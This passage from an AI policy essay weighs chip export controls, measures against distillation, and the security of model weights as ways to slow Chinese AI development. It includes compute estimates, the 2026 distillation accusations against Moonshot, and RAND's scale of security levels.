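The rule cannot have caused all of this. Z.AI was already behind schedule when the rule took effect, and a source partly blamed the delay on American companies' defences against distillation. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month and claims that a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size. The forecasts come from anonymous people, and Moonshot was already looking for computing power in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers. But the threat seems to have changed Moonshot's plans, since the company reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

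If the interval between Moonshot's releases did double, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. The company would then trail the frontier by an extra three months on average, even if each release were as close to it as before. That would be a substantial change for a country whose best models are about half a year behind, though other Chinese companies could partly make up for it. Triolo thinks Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than their competitors do.

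### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics object that the controls push China to make its own chips and use them more efficiently. The 2025 Hindustan Times opinion piece *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy* called the policy a failure because Z.AI, while under American sanctions, had produced a strong model that ran on only eight Nvidia H20 chips. But training the model took far more than eight chips, and the H20 is an American chip that Nvidia needed Washington's approval to sell.

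Efficiency is a weaker objection to chip restrictions than it appears. A method that halves the compute needed for a given result helps any company that uses it, and a company with 16 times the chips gains more in total. A company with fewer chips can get ahead through efficiency only if it keeps finding better methods than the leader and keeps them secret, which is hard while publishing models and papers.

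The objection about domestic chips is stronger. A Chinese laboratory that can't buy all the Nvidia chips it wants will spend months adapting its software to Huawei's, which it would otherwise have little reason to do, and its orders will help Huawei improve. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but that the switch could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at a competitive level.

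The case for export controls on chips therefore depends largely on when a lead in AI would matter most. Someone who expects the decisive period to come within two or three years has good reason to accept that the controls may produce a stronger Huawei by 2035, while someone who expects the competition to last for decades might prefer to keep China dependent on American chips. But China was trying to build its own chip industry before the controls, so selling it more chips would probably only delay its independence.

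### How copying through outputs works

A laboratory that distils a stronger model collects that model's answers, discards the bad ones, such as programs that fail their tests, and trains its own model to predict the rest token by token. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts. The most useful outputs are the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, because they show how to reach a solution. Providers therefore often hide these steps or show only a summary.

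This takes little compute. Suppose that a laboratory collects 200 million answers of 1,000 tokens each and trains a model with 32 billion active weights on them, about as many as Kimi K2 uses for each token. At 6 operations per active weight per token, the training takes

6 × 32 billion × 200 billion ≈ 3.8 × 10²² operations,

or about 1 percent of what Kimi K2 Thinking took. But the laboratory has to have a capable model to start with. Chan explains that distillation mostly helps with post-training, so blocking it slows the smaller updates between flagships, whereas a shortage of chips affects the long initial training run that each new flagship needs.

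Amodei is probably right that a laboratory relying on distillation alone will stay behind the developer whose model it copies. A student model can't copy solutions to problems that its teacher can't solve, and by the time it has learned from the teacher, the teacher's developer is working on a successor. Other laboratories also can't distil a model that only its developer can use.

A student model can still surpass its teacher on some tasks. If the teacher solves a problem 20 percent of the time, ten independent attempts have an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of producing at least one correct solution. A laboratory that trains the student only on solutions that pass an automatic check may produce a model that succeeds more often than the teacher did on its first attempt. The laboratory can then let the student practise further by itself. This works best for mathematics and programming, where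 a computer can check the answers, and it takes a lot of compute. Distillation can therefore give a rival a better starting point for overtaking the leader, but the rival needs chips to go further.

### The distillation disputes of 2026

In July, the American government accused Moonshot of distilling American models. Moonshot denied it, and several AI researchers questioned whether the accusation was technically plausible, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). Distillation cannot fully explain Kimi K3, since somebody had to train a base model with 2.8 trillion weights before it could learn much from another model's answers.

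The companies' accusations became more specific in September. Anthropic attributed nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Both companies relied on their own records, which outsiders cannot easily check, and both compete with the developers they accused.

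Moonshot told Chinese media in July that Kimi K3's improvements came from changes to its architecture. That could be true even if the company also trained on Claude's answers, because better architecture and better training data help in different ways. The Business Times quotes a person familiar with Moonshot as saying that American safeguards against distillation had slowed its work, and that it had started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. If so, Moonshot did use distillation, though perhaps not for K3's improvements.

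GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026) cites evidence from outside the American companies. Reuters journalists examined more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements, and concluded that Chinese models learn from the answers of ChatGPT and other American models. The practice therefore seems common, but the evidence doesn't show how much of any particular model's ability comes from it.

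Moonshot's reported move to Google and Meta also shows the limits of one provider acting alone. A laboratory needs only one provider with a strong model and weak defences, so blocking works only if every leading provider takes part. It would fail completely if a frontier model were published, because no provider could then block anyone from using that model.

### Theft of weights

Withholding a model achieves little against a state that can steal it. The state gets the same model it would have downloaded, while hospitals and researchers still lack access. The developer might not notice the theft, and its government could then rely on a lead it no longer had.

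A model's weights are a large file, but an easy one to move. A trillion weights at one byte each is 8 × 10¹² bits, which an intruder with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy in a little over two hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same copy would take more than nine days, giving security staff a much better chance of noticing.

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND proposed a scale for this kind of security in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which describes 38 ways to attack a developer, from hacking to bribing staff. Each level names the attackers that the developer's defences should probably stop:

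| Security level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

In their RAND report, Nevo and colleagues define security level 4 as enough to stop theft by about 100 skilled people with a year and up to $10 million, and level 5 as enough to stop about 1,000 people with several years and up to $1 billion. They thought level 5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

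Withholding a model to keep it from rival states requires a high level of security. If a model could give its owner permanent military superiority, a rival that understood this would make stealing it a top priority, and only level 5 security would be enough. Anyone who withholds a model for this reason but protects it at level 3 mainly keeps it from people who would not have achieved military superiority anyway.

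Developers' public statements fall well short of that. When Anthropic adopted stricter security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most other attackers. It explicitly excluded state programmes that target the company with new methods or recruit its employees, so the standard was at best close to RAND's level 3. The company also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommends level 4 for a future model that could fully automate AI research, but this does not show how well the company protects its current models.

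As AI models get better at hacking, any fixed set of defences becomes less secure. A criminal group with a model like Claude Mythos Preview may be able to carry out attacks that used to require a state agency. However, the developer can use the same model, usually earlier, to look for security flaws in its own systems.

### A model one year ahead of the rival

Suppose that an American company finishes a model that China could otherwise match in a year. Each measure would affect a different way for China to get it:

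| Measure | Route it closes or narrows | Routes it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Download | Theft, distillation of a hosted version, China's own training |
| Chip controls | China's own training; running many copies | Download, theft, most distillation |
| Action against distillation | Copying through hosted access | Download, theft, China's own training |
| Security of weights | Theft | Distillation, China's own training, download if the company publishes |

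China will presumably use the fastest route available. Suppose, for illustration, that theft would take 2 months, distillation 6 months to produce a good enough model, and China's own training 12 months, or 18 with tighter chip controls.

| Policy | Fastest remaining route | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | Download | None |
| Withhold with weak security | Theft | 2 months |
| Withhold with strong security | Distillation | 6 months |
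| Also block distillation | China's own training | 12 months |
| Also tighten chip controls | Slower training in China | 18 months |

Tightening chip controls adds six months in the last row, but nothing if China can download the model on the day of release. Withholding adds only two months if the weights are easy to steal. When the leader is this far ahead, the narrower measures therefore complement withholding but cannot replace it. Chip controls come closest to replacing it, because they also limit what China can do with a model it has downloaded. If each copy needs eight chips, an army with 80,000 to spare can run 10,000 copies, which might be plenty for hacking but far too few for the weapons research that Aschenbrenner imagines.

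If China's own models are instead as good as the American ones, withholding a model adds no delay, and guarding the weights or blocking distillation adds very little. Tighter chip controls would still slow China's next model, even a secret one, so in this case Amodei is right that they do more than any decision about publication. In late 2026 China is about half a year behind, which puts the actual situation between the two cases.

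The narrower measures also have drawbacks. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where many customers have no connection to China. A provider has to monitor its users closely to catch distillation. Strong security usually lets fewer employees access the weights, which leaves fewer people to notice if a company's leaders misuse the model. Still, researchers, hospitals and small companies lose much less under these measures than they would if developers stopped publishing capable models.

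The narrower measures are little better than withholding models at preventing repression at home. Reading a whole country's messages takes only about 1,000 H100s, and smugglers may have brought China 25 times as many chips in a few months. The government also doesn't need to steal or distil models, because suitable ones are already free to download. Chip controls could still limit more demanding kinds of surveillance, such as using a frontier model to monitor every citizen continuously.
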